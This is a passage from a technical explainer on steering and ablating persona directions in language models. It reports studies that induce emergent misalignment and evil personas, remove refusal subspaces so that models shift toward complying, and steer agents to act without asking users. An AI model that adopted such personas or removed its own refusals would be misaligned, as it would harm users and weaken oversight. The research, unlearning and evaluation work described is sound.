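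Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let m be the midpoint of the feature's two values and Δ the opposite prompt's value minus the current one. Replacing the current value with r then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − r) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the opposite prompt's value. If the formal answer is at 7 and the casual one at 2, the midpoint m is 4.5 and the difference Δ is −5, so setting the projection to zero gives a dose of −1.8, well past the casual value. If the two values are 5 and 4, setting the projection to zero gives a dose of −9, so the same procedure can be a moderate intervention on one prompt and an extreme one on another.

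### Why the control must do as much damage

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are evil, and an intervention turns half of all answers into nonsense, regardless of content. If nonsense counts as "not evil", the rate of evil answers falls to about 10%, even though the intervention affected evil answers no more than others.

Removing one random direction may not expose this problem, because the direction barely overlaps with the activation and removing it usually does too little damage. A fair control has to lower coherence as much as the real removal does, for example by removing several random directions at once or removing them at more layers.

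Scoring only the readable answers doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried several standard methods for making Llama-3.1-8B forget its impolite persona. One method scored 73.7 out of 100 for forgetting, but the judge could assess only 19 of its 250 answers, and response quality was 1.1 out of 100.

### Adding and removing a misaligned persona

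Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested both adding and removing the feature in Qwen2.5-32B. They induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on insecure code or bad medical advice. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, usually sampling 800 answers in total. Their misalignment rates are the share of all answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned.

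The direction used in the addition test was the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers in models fine-tuned on insecure code. This direction was added to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. For example, a direction from a fine-tuned chat model was added to the raw base model. If the recipient then shows misalignment, it can't have learned it from the harmful fine-tuning.

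Over three training runs, an average of 2.83% of answers were misaligned after this "transplant", compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal size. In a larger test on another run, with 2,000 answers per condition, 3.55% were misaligned with the direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with no steering. A sentiment direction, tested on 800 answers, gave 0.38%. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions.

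The effect is specific but small, at about 23 of 800 answers (2.83%) compared with about 9 for a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt also left out another training run because its model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. The contrast was weaker on 20 new questions, at 6.3% with the direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with none.

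The removal test used the chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice because it had more misalignment to remove. Removing that model's own misalignment direction in the most effective group of layers cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random removal matched for coherence left it near 22%. Removing the direction at all layers cut the rate to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. These figures come from one training run.

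Two other directions, the one from the insecure-code model and a persona vector for evil, failed the removal test. Drake and Eberstadt built the persona vector with Chen and colleagues' method in the chat model before any fine-tuning, without using the eight questions.

| Direction | Misalignment when added | Misalignment when removed from the medical-advice model |
|---|---|---|
| From the insecure-code model | 3.55% in the base model (random: 0.90%) | No reduction |
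| Independent persona vector | 11.5% in the chat model (random: 0%) | 27.3%, up from 21.0% |
| From the medical-advice model itself | Modest, clear only at the highest strength | 9.8%, down from 21.4% |

No direction in the table clearly passes both tests. The paper presents strong evidence that one direction can produce misalignment and that the model partly depends on a different one.

The independent vector may have failed because it was removed at the last layer, where removal acts directly on the model's output. Removing it at every layer did lower misalignment to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were then coherent prose. Drake and Eberstadt therefore don't claim that this vector is necessary.

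Even the effect of adding a direction depends on the model it is added to. In the chat model, the insecure-code direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800 at the same strength at which the independent vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned.

### Why adding can work when removing fails

Partial overlap between directions would explain much of this pattern. Suppose misalignment depends on the projection onto a direction u, and the experimenter has a direction v whose cosine similarity with u is c. Adding αv raises the projection onto u by αc, as with the early OLMo vectors, and the experimenter can increase α to get a larger effect.

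Removal has no such adjustment. If the part of the activation that carries the trait is s·u and c is 0.3, removing v leaves a projection onto u of

s(1 − c²) = s(1 − 0.09) = 0.91s

Removing v therefore takes away only 9% of the trait's signal, although adding enough of v could produce the trait in full. A vector with modest overlap can pass every steering test and still fail the removal test.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that overlap of this sort is common. They compared misalignment directions from four harmful datasets, after correcting for the few directions along which all activations vary a lot. The insecure-code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences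 between datasets. They conclude that the misaligned persona is a partly shared group of directions rather than one axis.

### Subtracting the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt found an exception to the simplest causal account, in which reducing the direction reduces the persona. They subtracted the medical misalignment direction from the activations while fine-tuning the model on the bad medical advice, then tested the finished model without the subtraction.

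| Model | No steering in training | Direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

Misalignment rose in all three training runs at each size, so this result rests on more training runs than the ablation does.

Compensation during training is a plausible explanation. Suppose training pushes the projection toward 5 while the experimenter keeps subtracting 3 (invented numbers). The weights then learn to produce 8, and the projection stays at 8 once the subtraction stops. Chen and colleagues had seen the reverse effect, where *adding* a persona vector during training left the finished model with less of the trait. The direction can therefore have a causal role in both experiments, even though its effect in a finished model doesn't predict the effect of intervening during training.

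Removing the direction during training on insecure code did reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt projected it out while training LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to otherwise fixed weights. The share of misaligned answers was 0.75% to 1.62%, compared with 4.75% to 5.50% in three runs without the intervention. Removing random directions instead gave 4.38% to 6.00%.

They attribute the contrast to the training data. In their account, misalignment is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it makes the model learn the task another way, but with bad medical advice it is part of the solution. However, the experiments also differed in the operation used, the layers treated and the fine-tuning method. The operation could matter because training can overcome a fixed subtraction by changing the weights to produce more of the direction, whereas projection removes whatever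 the weights produce along it at the treated layers. Projecting the direction out during training on medical advice would help separate these explanations.

### When removal changes nothing

Danilov and colleagues chose to steer autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B-IT partly because removing them had been uninformative. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They give no figures, but they suggest two reasons. An autoencoder may split one variable over several features, so the remaining features still carry it. The model may also represent the same information at several tokens and recompute it after the feature is removed at one of them.

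The backup components mentioned earlier can also offset a removal, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* described it in 2023 as an emergent property of language models. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda attributed it in 2024 partly to normalisation and partly to neurons in late layers that normally oppose an earlier attention head. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

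More recent work suggests that much of this "repair" is going on before anyone removes anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues propose a specific mechanism, which they tested in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed those neurons by different doses and measured how much 81 later directions contributed:

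contribution = own part + γλ

Of the 81 directions, 68 reliably followed this line for doses between −1 and 1. In 52 of them γ was negative, which makes them *counterweights* that oppose the main neurons in normal operation and oppose them less as the main signal weakens. The line also predicted responses to doses not used to fit it, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would not have produced a straight line.

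In an invented example, a formality feature adds 4 to the model's preference for "You" over "Yep", and another part of the model responds to the feature by subtracting 1.5. Removing the feature also stops this subtraction, so the preference falls by 2.5 instead of 4, and the feature looks less important than it is.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, so personas may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested Pythia-410M by disabling ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one by one. As more heads were disabled, backup components contributed more, and the heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. In a long answer, the words already written may also restore the trait.

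A feature can therefore matter a great deal even if removing it leaves the persona unchanged. The result is more informative if the experimenter shows that the projection stayed low in later layers and that the same procedure works on a feature whose role is already known. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, the medical model's own direction provided the second check. Removing it worked in the same run in which removing the independent vector failed.

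### Removing several features together

The usual remedy is to remove all the suspected carriers at once. The shop's chatbot might contain something close to an OR gate, with either of two features nearly enough to keep it formal (invented numbers):

| Removed | Formality score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | – |
| Feature A | 78 | 2 |
| Feature B | 77 | 3 |
| A and B | 30 | 50 |

Testing the features one at a time would have made both look unimportant. But testing every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 experiments, and testing larger groups would take far more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to search for backup components with fewer experiments. The experimenter removes the main components, then removes each remaining candidate in turn and compares the effect with that of removing the same candidate from the intact model. A candidate that matters only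 after the main components are gone is probably a backup. For a persona, one could remove the best-known direction, look for another that now predicts the trait, and repeat.

Removing each additional feature takes away more than the trait. A formality feature may also help the model write legal English, and its backup may also carry respect for the customer. Removing both could make the answers casual, legally vague and rude. A single random direction is then no longer a fair control. A fair test compares the group of removed features with other groups of the same size that the model uses about as heavily, when the outputs are equally coherent.

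As with the choice of a layer, the search and the final test need different questions. If the result holds up, it supports a claim about the whole group of removed features. For example, if removing 20 features makes a chatbot casual, that is evidence that its formality depends on something in those 20, but not that a single feature controls it.

### Removing a persona from the weights

All these removals last only while someone intervenes in the model's computation, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the intervention. Li and colleagues instead change the weights so that the persona is hard to bring out even on request. The edited model may still be able to describe sycophancy, but it should no longer flatter users when a system prompt tells it to.

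Their method, PACE, starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one with the unwanted persona and one with a desirable counterpart, such as impolite and respectful. The difference of means gives a direction v. The model then trains on prompts that ask for the unwanted persona, with two penalties on the activation just before the answer begins. The *erasure* penalty is

max(0, v·h − v·h′ + margin)

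where h′ is the original model's activation on the counterpart prompt. It falls to zero once the projection is below the counterpart's by the margin, so training has no reason to push further. The *anchoring* penalty turns the rest of the activation, the part perpendicular to v, towards the counterpart's.

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B before and after the edit. Higher is better in every column, and general ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

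| Persona removed | Forgetting | Response quality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 68.7 → 64.3 |

Three of the four personas almost vanished without any loss of response quality, so broken text can't explain their disappearance. But the edits lowered general ability by three to five points.

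Comparing the penalties also tests how much of the persona the single direction v carries. The original Gemma-4-12B scored 0.2 for forgetting sycophancy. Erasure alone raised the score to 18.3, anchoring alone to 14.9, and both together to 59.2. Lowering the projection onto v removed only a small part of the persona in this test. Most of the gain came from changing the rest of the activation as well, as one would expect if v carried only part of what makes the model sycophantic.

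Li and colleagues define a persona as inaccessible if it stays below a chosen level for *every* prompt that requests it, which no finite set of prompts can confirm. They therefore had another model write five prompts for each question, using the earlier replies to improve each new prompt, and counted the answer that showed the persona most strongly. The edited Llama's forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, so prompting could still bring out part of both personas. The score for impoliteness stayed at 100.

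## What else changes when a persona is steered?

When a shop steers its chatbot towards formality, the chatbot may also give longer answers, show less sympathy for angry customers or add more warnings about the small print. An experiment that scores only formality and coherence would miss these changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours every time they steered one of them.

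### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

The behaviours range from empathy and humour to writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. For each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it reliably moved its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

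Some behaviours, such as writing unit tests, can appear only on suitable prompts. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector and prompt, they sampled four answers at each of five strengths within a range that kept the text intact, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

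For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the judge's score. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in a matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. In an invented example, the chatbot's empathy scores are 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2 at formality strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is −10, so empathy falls by 0.4 points over the whole range.

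In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers tested 3,432 entries for side effects. At the usual 5% level, about 170 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects at all. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

That result and all those before it count as significant. The aim is to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results.

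After this correction, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but a few were far larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised "initiative", the habit of volunteering suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the normal strength, though this control covered six entries of the matrix.

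A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Some vectors led to more initiative, examples and background, while others led to short, minimal answers. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the part of each score that length predicted, so it wasn't simply the judge scoring longer answers higher. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. So if a "formality" vector makes answers more elaborate, many other scores are likely to change too. However, about half of the individual side effects owed more to other patterns.

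The human check on these scores was weak. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's rankings agreed with the judge's closely enough to pass a preset test for only four of the behaviours.

### Why the angle between two vectors is a poor guide

The cosine similarity between two vectors might be a convenient way to predict side effects. If the vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty point in similar directions, steering towards either should increase both.

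In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps an exhaustive answer has room for caveats, while an answer full of doubts covers less of the topic. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors can't correctly predict the signs of both effects, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

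Such reversals, where the two effects had opposite signs, occurred in 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions. The best of several cosine-based measures explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting. A small cosine with the refusal direction was not evidence of safety either, because that cosine did not rise with the measured effect on refusal.

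Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found similar asymmetries by removing directions instead of adding them. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a two-dimensional subspace for each category of refused request, such as copyright or deception. They then removed one category's subspace at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing over complying in every category. In Llama-3-8B, the removal shifted this preference, measured in log-probability, by an average of 4.06 in its own category and 3.71 in the others. Removing random subspaces had 147 to 319 times less effect in the three smaller models tested. Overlap between two subspaces showed which categories could affect each other but did not reliably predict how much. Some spillover is unsurprising because every category ends in the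 same choice between refusing and complying. Personas with less in common may affect each other less.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues propose a way to forecast how steering one behaviour will affect another. It uses a steering vector for the behaviour being changed and a probe for the behaviour being measured, so the forecast can differ when the two behaviours swap roles.

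1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from the model. Record their activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r to predict its score from the later activations.
3. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Pass the steering vector v through the map and compare the result with the probe:

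predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

A positive number predicts an increase in the measured behaviour, and a negative number predicts a decrease.

Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second behaviour even when steering towards the second decreases the first. For example, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) with probe (1, −1), and the uncertainty vector is (0.6, 0.8) with probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty changes thoroughness by (0.6, 0.8) · (1, −1) = −0.2. Each vector still increases its own behaviour, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6 in either order.

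The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had withheld. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Raw cosine similarity got the sign right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time among the tenth it ranked largest, and the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error. Cosine similarity must get every reversal wrong, but it can still get many of the other signs right.

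The new method's advantage is clearer when it ranks all the side effects of a new vector. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector. It is worse at predicting how large the side effects will be, and a behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors predicts that better. The top tenth of its predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects, so the shop could use the forecast to decide what to check first but would still have to run the steered chatbot.

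### Five vectors and one tendency to act

Steering vectors that point in unrelated directions can still have much the same effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent using Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector.

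The model then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions to the user from 1.04 per scenario without steering to 0.12, and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The vector had no significant effect when Yap applied it only while the model was generating text, so the choice between asking and acting may depend on computation that happens while the model processes the prompt.

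The other four vectors also led to fewer questions in the model's output. The table gives the effect of each vector at strength 2 as Cohen's d, the difference between steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Vector added | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
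| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

The persistence vector made the model give up sooner, and the deference vector made it defer less. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change the same tendency, to act rather than ask, although no two had a cosine similarity above 0.09. This is possible because perpendicular vectors can affect the same decision. For example, if the decision to act depends on the sum of two numbers, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the pair raises the sum by 1.

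The evidence is stronger for some vectors than for others. Yap scored deference as the exact opposite of autonomy, so the two scores are one measure, shown in the table's first column. A run with no tool calls also counts as autonomous, even if the model did nothing useful. The model made no tool calls in 38% of unsteered runs and 70% of runs in the condition reported for the risk-taking vector. The large effects of 1.29 may therefore partly reflect the model no longer using tools. "Other tool calls" is a better measure of how much the model acts, and on that measure the persistence and risk-taking vectors had only small effects that were not statistically significant.

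The near-zero cosines are also hard to interpret because most of the vectors come from different layers. The tool-use and risk-taking vectors do share a layer, and their cosine was −0.065. Probes predicted the two traits about equally well, but only the tool-use vector clearly increased its own trait. Risk-taking is therefore another trait that a probe can predict but that its vector does not clearly control.

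The vectors also produced different mixes of tool calls. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% were web searches.

### Styles on new tasks and in combination

A style vector can also work on one task and fail on another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built persona vectors in the usual way, then chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

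Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least steerable. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that the models already tend to use and that affect the whole answer. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so steering every token by the same amount works poorly for it.

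The steering vectors were tuned on short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When the same settings were used for summaries and emails, many scores changed substantially. Headed sections and second-person narration became much weaker in both models, while tweet style became stronger. The new tasks were also scored by a different judge on a different scale, which may explain part of the change.

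Combining two vectors lowered the trait scores by 16 to 40 points on average, compared with steering for each trait alone. Interference between the vectors explains only part of this drop, because some methods averaged the vectors, which halves the strength of each. Two methods kept the tuned strengths, one by adding the vectors at different layers and the other by first subtracting from one vector its overlap with the other. Scores still fell by 16 to 29 points with these methods, and average coherence was only 37 to 56. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles.

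Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, suggest that such failures may occur because a vector found in ordinary activations stops working once another vector has shifted those activations. They therefore trained their vectors in sequence, training each new one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors had shifted by varying amounts. They tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, and higher perplexity means less natural text.

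| Steering | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

The separate vectors damaged the text and barely changed the traits, while the sequential vectors changed all three traits with much less damage. This interference is therefore partly caused by the vectors themselves, and better training can reduce it. But the scores come from the model's self-descriptions on a personality questionnaire, so they may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

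Simpler ways to reduce interference between vectors have worked less well. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that two tone vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so choosing a different layer changes the interference without removing it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all the Big Five vectors perpendicular substantially weakened steering. Its final method separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, on the view that some overlap is necessary for coherent text.

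### Does a side effect refute the claim of control?

A side effect contradicts the claim that a feature changes little else, but not the claim that adding the feature produces the trait. It counts more against a single "formality feature" if the vector mixes two things that the model can vary separately than if the traits go together in meaning or ordinary use. For example, a warmer answer may be longer because reassurance takes words.

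Side effects also occur without any steering vector. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) prompted eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional, while keeping answers to similar lengths. In everyday conversation, the judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's friendly answer more professional than its neutral one in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. Gemma-4-E4B's friendly answers contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes, and the words that make an answer friendly can also make it less professional.

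Repairing such a side effect often weakened the style the user had asked for. When Cho and colleagues steered towards the affected style, its score improved by 19.2 points on average, but the requested style's score fell by 21.9. Asking for both changes in the prompt worked better, as the affected style gained 28.5 points and the requested style lost 13.5.

Steering can change a correlated trait less than the target trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.601, yet steering with the nervous vector changed carelessness less than nervousness. It is more worrying when a side effect is larger than the intended effect. Yap's persistence vector had its largest effect on whether the model asked the user, so "persistence" is probably the wrong name for what it controls.

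A researcher can test whether a formality vector also captures answer length by building a second vector from equal numbers of long formal, short formal, long casual and short casual answers, so that length cancels out. The matched sentence pairs in *Persona Non Grata* follow the same principle.

The researcher then steers with both vectors on new questions, adjusting the strengths until each raises formality by the same amount. Without this adjustment, a weaker vector would seem to have fewer side effects merely because it does less of everything. Suppose the original vector adds 40 points of formality and 60 words (all numbers invented). The balanced vector might give any of these results:

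| Formality | Length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +40 | +5 words | The original vector mixed formality with length |
| +40 | +55 words | The model tends to express formality in longer answers |
| +5 at most | +5 words | The original vector worked mainly through length, or balancing removed part of the style |

Making the formality vector perpendicular to the length vector can't replace this experiment. It removes their overlap at one layer, but later layers may still turn formality into extra words. If the two traits share a direction, it also removes part of the formality.

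According to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at revising its answers for good reasons. Giving in to a baseless objection and accepting a sound correction both produce a changed answer, so a vector built from changed and unchanged answers could easily mix the two. A balanced set of examples would include objections with and without good evidence, and both changed and unchanged answers to each kind.

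Balancing works only for side effects the researcher has thought of. The researcher can use a broad screen like that of Ong and colleagues to identify possible side effects, then use the balanced comparison to test the ones that matter for the intended use.

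## How can one show that unwanted changes stay within a bound?

Suppose the shop decides that its formality vector may make the chatbot's answers slightly longer, but the chatbot must still get prices and return periods right. A test can show that steering lowers accuracy by less than a stated amount, though no finite test can show that accuracy stays exactly the same. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check that a generic drug works as well as the original, and their methods can be applied to steering with almost no changes.

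### Why "no significant difference" is not a bound

Finding no statistically significant difference in accuracy with and without steering doesn't show that steering did no harm, because a small enough test will nearly always give that result. In an invented example, a steered chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 8 wrong that it got right without steering, and 3 right that it got wrong without steering. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points. An exact test gives p = 0.23, so the fall isn't significant, but the same data are compatible with a fall of about 10 points.

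This mistake was once common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found a similar gap in claims about compression, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Developers often describe the smaller model as practically equal to the original, but none of the 16 such claims that Singh audited came with a numerical margin stated beforehand. Singh also analysed 309 comparisons from one vendor's releases. The data established equivalence within 2 points in 17% of them, and neither equivalence nor a difference in 78%. A steered model is also a slightly altered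 version of another model, so the same statistical methods apply.

### Testing against a margin

If only losses matter, the researcher needs a *non-inferiority* test. For accuracy and a margin m, steering passes if

lower confidence limit for the change in accuracy > −m

If a change in either direction matters, as it may for answer length, the researcher needs an *equivalence* test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie between −m and +m. According to *Through the looking glass*, equivalence trials typically use a 90% interval. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each bound.

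Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. A researcher who observes a loss of 2.4 points and then chooses a margin of 3 has tested very little. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes the margin as a judgement about what is important, which researchers should justify before the trial. For the shop, a margin of 2 points means accepting up to 20 more wrong answers in every 1,000, which might be fine for questions about jacket colours but unacceptable for questions about refunds.

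In an invented example with a 2-point margin, accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 89%. If the researcher treats the steered and unsteered results as coming from two separate sets of questions, the standard error and the one-sided 95% limit are

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10/1000 + 0.89 × 0.11/1000) ≈ 1.37 points

limit = −1 − 1.645 × 1.37 ≈ −3.3 points

The limit lies beyond −2, so steering fails. But this calculation wastes information, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. Suppose steering lost 30 correct answers, gained 20 and left the other 950 as right or wrong as before. Each question then contributes −1, +1 or 0, and only the 5% of questions that changed add much to the uncertainty:

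SE = √((0.05 − 0.01²)/1000) ≈ 0.71 points

limit = −1 − 1.645 × 0.71 ≈ −2.2 points

Steering still fails, although the observed loss is only half the margin, because the test can't rule out a true loss of more than 2 points. Failing doesn't show that the true loss is that large. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error halves, the limit becomes −1.6 and steering passes.

The significance test would have led to the opposite decisions. With 1,000 questions, the loss isn't significant (p ≈ 0.20), so someone relying on this test would have approved the steering. With 4,000, the loss is significant (p ≈ 0.006), so that person would have rejected it, even though the evidence was now good enough to accept it. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example. Four models had detectably different accuracy in the two languages, by up to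 4.8 points. Yet all 12 models tested for equivalence were within the benchmark's 10-point margin, which would be far too wide for the shop.

The researcher can estimate the required number of questions in advance:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (share of answers that change) / (margin − expected loss)²

If 5% of answers change and the expected loss is 1 point, about 3,100 questions give an 80% chance of passing. Singh uses this formula with an expected loss of zero. In typical comparisons on MMLU, 14% of answers changed between right and wrong, so a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions. GPQA, a harder exam, requires only 749 because fewer than 5% of its answers changed. A 1-point margin requires four times as many questions. Singh presents these as sample sizes that give an equivalence test an 80% chance of passing, but they give only the one-sided test that chance. An equivalence test can fail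 at either end and would pass about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula corrects this and raises the MMLU figure for a 2-point margin to about 3,000.

### Which metrics to include

Most of the measures below come from *SteerScope*, a suite for comparing steering methods introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Each measure can miss important damage.

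| What might change | Possible measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU's multiple-choice questions | Errors in written answers; facts about the shop |
| Reasoning | Maths problems scored on the final answer | Faulty steps that reach the right answer; reasoning outside maths |
| Instruction following | IFEval, which uses rules a program can check, such as a word limit | Whether the answer does what the user meant |
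| Factual accuracy | TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions | Invented details on other subjects |
| Safety behaviour | Rate of harmful answers and rate of refusals to harmless requests | Types of request that the test leaves out |
| Length | Words per answer | Different content at the same length |
| Fluency | A judge's rating, or perplexity on ordinary text | Well-written falsehoods |
| Overall disturbance | KL divergence on neutral prompts | Whether the changes matter |

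Safety needs both rates because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

The last row refers to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p gives the unsteered model's probabilities for the next token and q the steered model's, then

KL = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token))

Suppose steering changes the probability of "You" from 0.9 to 0.72 and that of "Yep" from 0.1 to 0.28 (invented numbers). The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.72) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.28) ≈ 0.098. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a bound requires only an upper limit.

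KL divergence captures changes that no benchmark covers, but the same 0.098 could come from replacing "thirty" with "sixty" in the return period. The test also requires prompts on which the trait should make no difference. Such prompts are easy to find for sycophancy, which appears when a user wants agreement, but they hardly exist for formality, because every answer has some degree of it. For formality, part of the divergence would therefore be the effect the shop wanted.

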